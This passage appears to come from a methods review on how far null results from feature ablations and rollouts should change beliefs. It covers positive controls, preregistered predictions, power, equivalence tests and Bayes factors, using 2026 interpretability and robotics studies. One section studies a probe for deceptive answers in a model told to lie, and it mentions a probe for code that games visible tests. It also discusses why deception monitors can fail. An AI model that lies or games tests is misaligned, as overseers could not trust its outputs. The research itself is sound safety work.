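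Null results at layer 16 of the larger model are weaker evidence that a feature is unimportant. About 26% of the controls had the right sign but fell short of the threshold, so the test missed roughly a third of the controls that worked as intended. A feature that failed the test there may still have a strong effect.

At layer 8 of the larger model, the positive control was invalid. Removing the gradient direction nearly always had the opposite of the intended effect, so the 7% detection rate does not measure the test's sensitivity. The test could evidently detect some effects, since 42% of the features passed, compared with 2% of matched control features. But a null for any particular feature is no more informative than it would have been without a positive control. The reversal may have occurred because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes, while removing a whole direction can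 be a large change. If the activations point against the gradient, removing that component can raise the token's score.

The researchers discarded the positive controls in both Pythia-410M settings because more than 10% had the wrong sign. In the two remaining settings, the test detected 90% of the controls. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same score to choose which settings to keep and to decide whether the test had detected a control.

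### Features that ablation missed

The researchers also added each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether this improved the model's prediction of the labelled token.

| | Activation supports the label | Activation does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation supports the label | 162 | 21 | 183 |
| Ablation does not | 100 | 122 | 222 |
| Total | 262 | 143 | 405 |

Of the 222 features that failed the ablation test, 100 passed the activation test. Redundancy could explain this. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that an extreme version of this pattern is possible in its simplified model. In its example, the decision has a margin of 1 and each component contributes 0.5, so removing any one component leaves the decision unchanged, but copying in any one component's value from the opposite case changes it.

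However, the 100 features are weaker evidence than the 183 that passed the ablation test. The activation test was not part of the original plan and had no matched control features. Adding many other directions of the same size might also have helped the model predict the labelled tokens. Like steering, the activation test doesn't show what a feature normally does. The 122 features that failed both tests are better candidates for having no role specific to their label, but the test's uneven sensitivity applies to them too.

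### Controls with weak effects

A positive control that the test always detects shows only that the test can detect effects of that strength. The gradient is an especially strong control because it is the direction to which the token's score is most sensitive. Suppose a typical control has a true S of 6, measured with a standard error of 1. The test would detect it almost every time, but would detect an effect one-third as strong only about half the time, and one-sixth as strong only 17% of the time. Similarly, SimpleARM's 90-point loss on PatternLock showed that a 50-episode cell can reveal a loss that large, but not that it can reveal a ten-point loss.

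Researchers can check how small an effect a test can detect by removing 10%, 30% and 100% of a direction known to matter. They can repeat each test on many examples and find the smallest removal that it detects at least 80% of the time. If that removal causes a larger loss than the one they care about, a null result for an unknown feature doesn't show that the feature is unimportant. For example, a success count would easily detect complete removal of Jin and colleagues' feature 21 but would almost certainly miss a halving of its strength.

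## Predictions registered before the ablation

When an ablation changes nothing, a researcher can usually find an explanation that suits her. She can blame redundancy or a small test if she hoped the feature matters, or take the null at face value if she hoped it doesn't. Registering a prediction removes much of this freedom. Before collecting the data, she writes down what she expects and which results would count against it, in a dated record she can't quietly change.

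### Six predictions for each of five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) registered predictions about a common mistake that language models make in mathematics. Partway through a long calculation, a model writes a plus where it needs a minus, or the reverse, and then continues correctly from the wrong expression. They collected such mistakes from five models on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the sign lead, the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. An intervention flips the sign if it pushes the lead below zero.

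The researchers used a first batch of 1,000 cases to choose which late layers to test and to set the direction in the activations that separates minus from plus. For each model, they then wrote six predictions with numeric pass marks and committed them to git, which keeps a dated history of every change, before computing any of that model's results on a second batch. The second batch had 2,253 cases across all the models. The table shows the main pass marks for two models, with changes in the sign lead given in logits.

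| Prediction | Pass mark, Mistral-Small | Result | Pass mark, Phi-4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The wrong sign takes the lead late in the network | At least 40% of determinant cases and 60% of integration cases | 52% and 56% | At least 80% and 95% | 95% and 92% |
| 2. The chosen layers push toward the written sign | Stated sign at each named layer | Met | Positive, and above control layers | Met |
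| 3. The sign direction carries the sign | Higher when the model wrote minus | +0.67 against −0.47 | Removing it at a chosen layer lowers the lead more than at a control layer | −0.21 and −0.18 against +0.12 and −0.10 |
| 4. Ablating the chosen layers together lowers the lead | Mean of −0.30 or lower; at least 20% of cases beat random layers | −0.32; 31% | No real effect: mean of −1.0 or higher; under 50% beat random layers | −0.19; 5% |
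| 5. The same signal matters beyond the errors | Subtracting it breaks at least 40% of correct answers | 74% | Subtracting it at one layer flips at most 10% of signs | 0% and 3% |
| 6. Subtracting the direction at two layers flips wrong signs | At least 20% of determinant errors | 58% | At most 10% | 4% |

Phi-4 is unusual because the researchers predicted that interventions on it would do almost nothing. Across the five models, they count 23 of 29 predictions as confirmed, five as near-misses and one as a miss. They withdrew the pass mark for a thirtieth prediction before measuring anything. All six predictions held for each of Phi-4 and Llama, five of six for each of Mistral and Qwen, and one of five for Gemma. One of Llama's six was a steering test that the researchers added after locking the plan and labelled exploratory. Leaving it out gives a stricter count of 22 of 28.

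The only prediction that failed was the one for Qwen. At the two registered layers, the direction separated minus from plus in the reverse of the predicted order, and the predicted order appeared only at layer 79. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a miss and treat the pattern at layer 79 as a finding about redundancy. Redundancy is a reasonable new hypothesis, but it needs to be tested on new data.

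Their explanation of Gemma's four near-misses is less convincing. They attribute the near-misses to having registered layers 55 and 58, when the later data pointed to layers 58 and 60. That choice could explain why the joint ablation fell short, with 26% of cases beating random layers instead of the required 30%. It doesn't explain the other three so easily. The first prediction counted every layer from 55 onward, so it already included layers 58 and 60. Layer 58, which is in both pairs, pushed against the written sign on average. The order of minus and plus was also reversed at layers 58 and 60. The researchers scored that reversal as a near-miss for Gemma, although a similar reversal was a miss for Qwen.

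The scoring also does not account for sampling error. Qwen passed a 60% threshold with 61.2% (90 of 147 cases), and Mistral narrowly missed the same threshold with 55.7% (39 of 70). The 95% intervals are 53% to 69% for Qwen and 44% to 67% for Mistral, so the true share could be above or below 60% for either model.

Phi's predicted null has better support. Subtracting the direction flipped 6 of 145 signs, and the 95% interval of 2% to 9% lies below the registered limit of 10%. The intervention clearly affected the model, lowering the sign lead by 8 logits on average. But the median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, so most signs did not flip. The null therefore applies to this strength of intervention; at a single layer and four times the strength, 12 of 57 signs flipped.

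The joint ablation is weaker evidence of a difference between the models, because the criteria for an effect and for no effect overlap. Mistral's mean of −0.32, with 31% of cases beating random layers, counted as confirming an effect, but the same two numbers would have met Phi's criteria for a null. Mistral's plan also had a criterion for cases with a large lead, which the result met. If a plan predicts effects in some components and nulls in others, its criteria should not let the same result confirm both.

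### Predicting a number

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, registered predicted quantities instead of minimum effects. The study involves training rather than ablation, but its predictions are unusually easy to score. Robot policies trained on noisy readings of an object's position learn to rely on those readings less. Malili measured how strongly a policy's movements respond to the reading, as a share α of the response in a policy trained without noise. Human demonstrators steer toward the object, so the robot's own posture also gives away roughly where the object is. A policy that combines the two sources according to their reliability should have

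α = V/(V + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and V is the error variance of the estimate from posture.

On one task, a simple network trained with 12 mm of noise kept about 60% of the normal response, which implies that √V is roughly 15 mm. Doubling the noise should then reduce α to about 0.27. The registered calculation, which treated each axis and moment separately, predicted 0.295, and the measured value was 0.315. An older theory, which estimates V from the demonstrations instead of from the trained policy, predicted 0.597. The registered tolerance was 0.10, so the result fits the first theory and contradicts the second. If Malili had predicted only that more noise lowers the response, the result would have fitted both theories.

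All ten predictions of this kind fell within tolerance, while the older theory missed all ten. The ten share calibration policies and use only two training seeds each, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

The registration record also includes failures. The older theory was Malili's first registered prediction, and it failed with an average error of 0.245 against a limit of 0.15. Malili also predicted that policies would fully follow a constant error in the reading once they controlled the robot. Of the 15 qualifying policies, 8 followed it fully and 7 partly, so the verdict was "mixed". A correction that had to remove half of the remaining error removed 48%, and Malili scored it as a failure.

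One registered formula used the wrong variance. Malili worked out the correction after seeing the results for one type of policy, labelled it as post hoc, and registered the corrected formula before analysing another type. The new prediction held, but it was so close to zero that the data couldn't distinguish it from zero. Registering the correction was still better than just explaining away the failed prediction, because it meant testing the new explanation on new data.

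Malili also predicted success rates of 76% and 40% for the new policies before running any rollouts of them. The policies succeeded in 76% and 38% of 120 episodes each. However, a curve that used only the amount of training noise fitted about as well, so the result shows that α can forecast success but not that it causes success.

### What to write down for a single feature

No published study appears to have registered a separate behavioural prediction for each feature of a network and then tested those predictions in rollouts. Mai and colleagues used SAE features to predict whether robot episodes would succeed, and they note that showing that the features play a causal role would require changing them during a rollout. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) comes closer. It registered predicted rates for two language-model agents under seven conditions, and the results contradicted 7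 of the 14 predictions. However, its ablations removed parts of the agents' software rather than features.

The closest work on features predicts a change in probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, calculated a predicted effect for each feature before comparing it with the real ablation. To a first approximation, setting a feature to zero changes the log-probability of an answer by

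−Σ fₜ (d · gₜ)

where fₜ is the feature's strength at token t, d is its direction and gₜ is the gradient of the log-probability at that token. Among ablations that had any effect, this prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from linear probes, which use only how a feature's activity varies with the answer, were right in 17–35%. In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 35% to 40%. The gradient anticipated both results.

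A researcher can use a gradient to predict the direction and size of each feature's effect, at least on the next token. A robot's success depends on hundreds of movements, so the researcher would probably need a small pilot to predict it.

The prediction also has to name the task. When *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the written instruction from a robot policy, success on LIBERO's Goal suite fell to 8.8%, while success on the other suites did not collapse. The Goal tasks share a scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. A prediction that "removing the instruction lowers success" would be right or wrong depending on the suite.

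The choice of outcome matters just as much. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 that each respond to one person's name. Ablating a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on average when that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet with fifteen of these features removed, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. A prediction that the preference for the feature's own name would fall would have succeeded, while a prediction about accuracy would have been nearly impossible to test.

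Here is how the researcher with the gripper signal could register her prediction, using an outcome and a sample size that can settle it:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the bowl on the plate, using a smooth bowl that often slips |
| Intervention | Set the gripper feature to zero for the whole episode |
| Outcome | Success in 200 matched pairs of episodes |
| Direction and size | A loss of at least 10 points |
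| Result that would count against it | A 95% interval that excludes any loss of 10 points or more |
| Power | About 85% for a true loss of 10 points |

The power figure assumes that 12% of pairs flip by chance, as in the SimpleARM study, and that the ablation adds only losses. If the feature does nothing, the interval will exclude a 10-point loss about 98% of the time. The experiment will therefore usually distinguish a 10-point loss from no loss. With 50 pairs, it would detect a 10-point loss only about a third of the time, and would rule one out only about half the time if the feature did nothing.

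Detecting a smaller predicted loss takes far more episodes. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that setting one component of a robot policy to zero reduced successes from 2,255 to 2,213 in 2,402 episodes. This loss of 1.7 points is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but in a cell of 50 episodes it would amount to less than one additional failure.

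### Confirmed, contradicted and undecided

The researcher's 95% interval for the loss can lead to three verdicts:

- If it runs from 4 to 16 points, the prediction is confirmed. There is a loss, and it may be as large as she predicted.
- If it runs from −5 to 5 points, the prediction is contradicted, because a 10-point loss is incompatible with the data. An interval from 2 to 8 would also contradict it, even though the feature has some effect.
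- If it runs from −4 to 15 points, the prediction is undecided. The data fit both a useless feature and the predicted loss.

Scoring every non-significant result as a failed prediction merges the last two verdicts. Suppose the researcher gives a prediction a 50% chance of being true. A null result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate should lower that chance to 17%. If the test has only 30% power and the same false-positive rate, a null result should lower it only to 42%.

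*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond when a user argues for a wrong answer, predicted that an internal probe would forecast the model's correctness better than the model's stated confidence does. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so this prediction is undecided. The researchers also predicted that stated confidence would rise under pressure, but it fell by 0.17. They report both hypotheses as unmet, but only the second result contradicts a prediction. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted that a geometric property would be stronger around active SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, fixed the smallest difference that would count, and found the reverse, which is another clear contradiction.

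It helps to agree in advance when a test is too weak to support a conclusion. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping a model's components into mechanisms. Mayner registered the prediction that a method using output gradients would beat one that groups components active at the same time. A loss for the gradient method would count as a refutation only if the other method worked. It did, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the gradient method scored −0.01. A later comparison required 256 matched pairs per cell but had none, so Mayner called it inconclusive.

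Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, shows why a count of passes needs a separate category for unmeasured candidates. Of 36 registered candidates, six qualified for measurement in the confirmation stage and three passed. Shan gave the thirty that did not qualify a p-value of 1, which is a sensible way to keep the correction for many tests strict. But a summary of "3 of 36" would omit that only three candidates failed a test and thirty were never measured.

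A paper can also report a negative result when its experiment was too small to settle the question. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that choosing a robot's actions by the activity of SAE features did not improve its success rate. The robot succeeded in one of four episodes with this method and in three of four with ordinary sampling (Fisher's test, p = 0.49). The original policy had succeeded in all four, so no method could have improved on it.

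Near-misses, where the effect is in the predicted direction but too small, should be labeled separately and not counted as confirmations. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of network layers that build in a known mathematical law, separates them from its 29 refuted predictions. Readers still need the interval around the measured effect to tell whether a near-miss contradicts the predicted size or is too imprecise to do so.

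### Three confirmations in twelve

Now suppose the researcher registers a prediction, for each of twelve features, that removing it will lower success from 90% to 82%. For each feature, she runs 50 episodes with it removed and a separate set of 50 baseline episodes. She uses a one-sided test at the 5% level because she has predicted a direction. Each test has a power of about 30%.

Three of the twelve tests are significant. This looks like a poor record, with nine failures. But if all twelve predictions are true, she should expect only 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 significant results. If none is true, she should expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. The binomial formula gives the probability of each count:

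| Confirmations | Probability if all 12 are true | Probability if none is true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 54% | 39 to 1 for none |
| 1 | 7% | 34% | 5 to 1 for none |
| 2 | 17% | 10% | 1.7 to 1 for all |
| 3 | 24% | 1.7% | 14 to 1 for all |
| 4 | 23% | 0.2% | 110 to 1 for all |

Each confirmation multiplies the odds in favour of "all true" by 0.30/0.05, or 6. Each null multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Three confirmations therefore multiply the odds by 216, and nine nulls reduce this to about 14. Each null is evidence against her predictions, but much weaker evidence than a confirmation is for them.

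### When the tests share a baseline

The calculation assumes that the twelve tests are independent. To save time, most researchers would run one set of 50 baseline episodes and compare every feature with it. An error in that baseline would then affect every comparison, as in the X-VLA results. If the baseline and the ablated cells are equally variable, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and under a normal approximation three confirmations then favour "all true" by only about 3 to 1.

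A larger shared baseline solves most of this problem. With 600 baseline episodes, as many as twelve separate baselines of 50 would need, the correlation falls to about 0.08. The power of each test also rises from about 30% to 40%, because the baseline adds less noise to each comparison.

It is also possible that only some of the twelve predictions are true. If six are true, the chance of exactly three confirmations is 22%, almost the same as the 24% when all are true. If three features have such strong effects that the test always detects them and the other nine have no effect, the chance is 63%. The result is therefore good evidence that some of the features matter, but weak evidence about how many.

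### Using all twelve results together

Counting significant results ignores the size of each loss. A feature with p = 0.06 and one with p = 0.90 both count as nulls. Averaging the twelve losses uses more of the data. With separate baselines, the standard error of a single loss is about 6.9 points, and that of the average is about 2.0. If every true loss is 8 points, the test of the average has a power of about 99%. With one shared baseline of 50 episodes, the standard error of the average is 4.5 points and the power is only about 55%, because averaging over features doesn't reduce the error in the baseline.

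The average shows whether the features matter as a group. If the researcher predicted a different loss for each feature, she can also check whether switching off the features she expected to matter most caused the largest losses. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by comparing the predicted order of the losses with the observed order. An error in a shared baseline shifts every observed loss by the same amount, which leaves the order unchanged. With twelve features, the correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant in a one-sided test.

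That threshold is hard to reach when the losses are noisy. If the true losses range evenly from 2 to 14 points and she predicts each one exactly, the expected correlation between predicted and observed losses is only a little under 0.6 with 50 episodes per feature. She would miss significance in perhaps four experiments out of ten. The method is also useless if all twelve features have the same effect, because there is no order to predict.

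A hierarchical model estimates the group and its members at once. It treats the twelve true losses as varying around a common average, and pulls each observed loss toward that average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. If the average is 8 points, the true losses have a standard deviation of 4 and each observation has a standard error of 6.9, the weight on a feature's own result is

4²/(4² + 6.9²) ≈ 0.25

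A feature with an observed loss of 0 then has an estimated loss of 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13, and one with an observed loss of 16 has an estimated loss of 10. The model treats the first feature's null as a noisy observation rather than as evidence that its effect is zero. The researcher can also include her predicted losses, so that the model pulls each feature's estimate toward its predicted loss, more strongly the more accurate the predictions were for the other features.

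These estimates depend on the features resembling each other. If three are essential and nine do nothing, the model will wrongly assign a loss to the nine unless it allows for two groups. Twelve noisy results will often be too few to tell whether there are one or two groups. The researcher should therefore register the model along with the predictions, and include a separate term for the shared baseline.

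### What registration cannot fix

Registering predictions limits selective reporting. Three significant features out of twelve are fairly strong evidence that some features matter, but three out of sixty is the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold if none did. A reader who sees only the three successes can't tell these cases apart without a registered list showing how many features were to be tested.

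Registering a prediction doesn't ensure that the experiment tests it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the researchers registered a predicted effect on the performance of language-model agents, then ran the confirmatory test with a different agent and outcome. The new outcome removed duplicate records before scoring, which blocked one of the two ways the effect could appear. The other, a decision to skip a step, never occurred in 120 episodes. Because the original plan was on record, the researchers could identify the mismatch, and they reported the null as a result about that decision rather than as a proper test of the hypothesis.

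A registered plan can also end a test before it produces a conclusive result. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned to repeat an experiment with an agent from another company. In a pilot, the failure under study occurred in none of 120 episodes, so the study followed its registered stopping rule and dropped that agent. This saved episodes but left open whether the main result would hold for the other company's agent.

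Registering a prediction also doesn't make a small test more powerful. A researcher with 600 matched pairs could test twelve features with 50 pairs each, or three features with 200 each. The first plan would detect about a third of real 10-point losses and leave many of the others undecided. The second would detect about 85%, but she would have to choose the three features before seeing any results.

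## A deception probe whose features do not drive behaviour

A researcher may have strong evidence from inside a model that a feature matters, and then find that removing it changes nothing. How much this null result should change her mind depends on what the internal evidence shows and what the test could have detected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones inside a model instructed to lie. The paper states that removing features closely aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour, but its figures show a modest effect on behaviour.

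### Two rankings of the same features

The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe is a direction w in the activations at layer 20, and a higher reading along w means the statement is more likely to be true. Given one true and one false statement, the probe gives the true one the higher reading about 98% of the time.

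They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking uses |w · d|, which measures how closely a feature's direction d lines up with the probe. The other uses the average size of the gradient of

M = logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to the feature's strength. This measures how much the model's preference for "True" would change if the feature became slightly stronger. The two rankings have little in common. Only 2 features are in the top 16 of both and 22 in the top 200 of both, although chance would give far fewer (0.02 and 2.4).

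Tiwari and colleagues called the features near the top of both rankings "shared". They compared them with an equal number of "probe-only" features, which rank high for alignment but not for the gradient, and an equal number of random ones. They subtracted each set's contribution from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. The table gives averages over five samples of 600 statements.

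| Features removed (16 each time) | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The 16 most aligned features include two that also have very large gradients. With a strict probe-only set, the answers flipped at the same 6.1% rate, and the probe's reading changed by 24%.

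### Six answers in a hundred

The probe-only features have a flip rate of 6.1%, which is small but higher than the rate of about 1% for random features. In a sample of 600 statements, 6.1% is about 37 flips, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from 4.5% to 8.4%. The whole interval is above the random rate, so the probe-only features do affect the answers.

The researchers also fitted the probe and ranked the features on half of the statements, then ran the ablations on the other half. In this test, removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5% of answers, and removing the shared features flipped 12.2%. So the probe-only features have between 50% and 70% of the effect of the shared ones, depending on the test. The 27% figure in the paper's abstract comes from removing 54 shared features.

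A smaller experiment could easily have produced a null result. With 50 statements, there would probably have been three flips for the probe-only features and none for the random ones, which gives p = 0.24 in Fisher's test.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.11 for the shared features, 0.05 for the 16 features most aligned with the probe and close to zero for random ones. On this measure too, the aligned features had about half the effect of the shared ones.

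Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does influence the model. The weakness is in ranking features by alignment, which ignores how active each feature is. Choosing features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading nearly tripled the flip rate, to 17.6%. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features drive the answers.

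### Eighty-six flips one way and four the other

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features flipped 86 of the model's 710 original "True" answers (12.1%) and 4 of its 90 original "False" answers (4.4%), a difference in rates with p = 0.03 on Fisher's test. Tiwari and colleagues take the 86 to 4 split as a sign that the features control the answer in a consistent direction, but the model had many more "True" answers to flip. The features probably do favour "True", but by a ratio of about three to one rather than twenty to one.

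The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means that about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Since the model had been told to deceive, the ablation made it follow the instruction slightly more often and did not make it more honest. A model that always lied would have an accuracy of zero, so this one was not lying consistently even before the ablation. It seems to have had a strong tendency to answer "True". The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that the features implement deception.

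The share of answers that flipped rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A researcher who tested only the full set would have greatly underestimated how much most of its features affect the answer.

### From information to action

The study used several kinds of internal measurement, which support different claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats reading a concept from a model's activations as evidence of association, and altering the concept as evidence of cause. There are several steps between a probe and a completed task, and each gives more direct evidence about behaviour than the one before.

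Activation and probe accuracy show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might read the instruction perfectly from a robot policy that would do the same task without an instruction. The information may also not be what the researcher has in mind. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if researchers train a truth probe only where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer and the answer the task calls for are the same in every example, so the probe could have learned either. The two differ only when the task calls for a lie, which is when a deception monitor is needed.

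Attribution methods such as gradients estimate the effect of a small change to a feature, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it entirely. If feature A has a gradient of 2 and a strength of 0.1, while feature B has a gradient of 0.5 and a strength of 4, a ranking by gradient puts A first. But removing A changes the output by about 0.2, and removing B changes it by about 2. This may be why the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. Guo and colleagues' predictions avoid this problem by including the feature's strength, but they can still fail if the output doesn't change in proportion to the feature.

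The change in output probabilities under ablation measures influence on the output directly, but it can mislead when averaged over different inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and found that few had a consistent effect on the output logits. In one of their tasks, the model is given a series of random words, then part of the series again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with copying might raise the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in the next. Its average effect on the logit of "enlarged" would then be close to zero, even if the feature mattered in every prompt.

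Researchers can also misinterpret a change in the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines claims about how language models explain their own decisions. In one model, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect of the real direction. A random direction with matching statistics did not, so using only the random control would have made the real direction look specific. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to a component merely because researchers can decode information from it and removing it hurts performance.

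Rollouts show how a component affects what the robot gets done. Output probabilities on recorded inputs leave out the consequences of a changed action, such as a bowl that slips and has to be picked up again. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes this limit for models that predict people's choices. Hiding past rewards from such a model may barely worsen its predictions even if the rewards influenced people, because the test keeps their original choices, including those that different rewards would have changed. Rollouts include the consequences of changed actions, but each one yields little data, and its success or failure can hide redundancy or a change in the robot's path.

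### How far a null should change a belief

Suppose the researcher is comparing two hypotheses: removing a feature causes a loss of a stated size, or it causes no loss. If the loss is real, the probability of a null result is 1 minus the power. If there is no loss, it is 1 minus the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

If internal evidence leads her to give the loss a probability of 80%, her prior odds are 4 to 1. With 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a null result multiplies those odds by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, which leaves odds of 2.9 to 1, or a probability of about 75%. With 95% power, a null result multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, and the probability falls to about 17%.

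A null result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one, because the test has more power to detect a large effect. With the 200 matched pairs the researcher planned for her gripper signal, the power is about 85% for a loss of 10 points but only about 40% for a loss of 5. If the probability before the test was 80% in each case, a null result would lower it to 39% for a 10-point loss and 72% for a 5-point loss.

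The power calculation also assumes that the ablation works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it leaves the relevant information in place. A test with a nominal power of 95% then has a real power of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, and a null result lowers the probability that the features drive behaviour only from 80% to 49%. Even with unlimited episodes, a null result can't lower that probability below 44%.

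Tiwari and colleagues saw this kind of failure with another probe, which detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's reading. Removing 50 features flipped 33% of the probe's decisions on the reconstruction, but only 2% on the model's real activations, because most of the signal lay in the part of the activations that the SAE had missed. They rightly treated this as a reason not to interpret SAE ablations for that probe.

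The prior probability also needs a justification. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, only 45% of the features strongly associated with a token passed the ablation test, so association alone would hardly justify a prior of 80%. The prior also must not come from the data the researcher is about to analyse. If she chose a feature because removing it hurt performance in ten pilot episodes, she can use those episodes to set her prior or include them in the test, but not both. Huang avoided using the same data twice by choosing the influential attention heads on one part of the examples and measuring their effects on the rest. The two parts ranked GPT-2's 144 heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.974), which is good evidence that the selection did not produce the ranking.

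Internal measurements made on the same prompts are also not independent evidence. A gradient and a change in output probabilities may both be large because of the same few unusual prompts, so multiplying the odds by a separate factor for each measurement would count those prompts twice.

### Testing whether an effect is negligible

The updating rule compares no effect with an effect of one stated size. Researchers often want to show instead that any effect is smaller than their equivalence margin. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, they should justify that margin on practical, clinical or economic grounds.

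An equivalence test then reverses the usual null hypothesis. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), the null is that |Δ| ≥ δ, where Δ is the true difference and δ is the equivalence margin, and the researcher looks for evidence that the difference is smaller. She runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss of δ or more and one against a gain of δ or more, and claims equivalence only if she can reject both. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts its full 5% in one tail, leaving 90% between them.

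*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) gives a worked example, testing whether emotional stories influence eight language models that decide on loans, medical priority and grade appeals according to fixed rules. Chun and Elkins compared each story with a neutral passage of similar length, and set an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points based on tolerances in those fields. Over about 14,600 responses, the stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The 90% interval, roughly −1.4 to +1.2, lies well inside the margin, and the larger of the two one-sided p-values is about 0.0001. The models could change their decisions when the facts changed, for example when a credit score rose above the required minimum, and they responded correctly to such changes in 82% of checks.

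A difference can also be both statistically significant and negligible. In a further test on immigration cases, the stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1, which excludes zero but stays within the 3-point margin. The evidence is less conclusive for the hardest version of the main experiment, where the researchers removed the rule against considering personal stories and mixed the story in with the facts. The change was +2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +5.8. Chun and Elkins describe this result as within the margin. That is true of the estimate, but the interval extends well past 3 points, so equivalence is undecided.

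Whether two methods count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing words to different parts of a language model. With a margin of 0.02 in the model's prediction error, 5 of 10 pairs of methods were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03, all 10 were, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result.

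For the probe-only features, the excess over random features is about 5.3 points, with a 90% interval from roughly 3.6 to 7.1. This would be negligible under a margin of 10 points but not 5, and Tiwari and colleagues don't give a margin.

A researcher who set no margin in advance can still report the smallest margin that her data would have satisfied. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to avoid choosing a threshold. Its tests use more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough for even a trivial effect to be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the same kind of figure but calls it an exclusion bound, which is safer because the data rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. In one replication the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

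### The Bayes factor

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is one

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one, so it multiplies the odds of no effect by 10. The updating rule above uses only whether a result was significant, whereas a Bayes factor uses the result itself. To calculate it, the researcher has to say how likely different effect sizes would be if there were an effect.

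Chun and Elkins used Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. Because studies of people in similar situations usually find values from 0.3 to 0.8, Chun and Elkins assumed that smaller effects are more likely than larger ones, with a typical size of 0.3. This gave a Bayes factor of 18.7 in favour of no effect. If the two hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect is now about 95%.

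The result depends on that assumption. When they varied the typical size from 0.1 to 1.0, the factor ranged from 6.2 to 62.5. A simple formula explains most of this. If the observed effect is zero and the effects expected under the alternative follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, or the positive half of one, then

BF₀₁ = √(1 + σ²/SE²)

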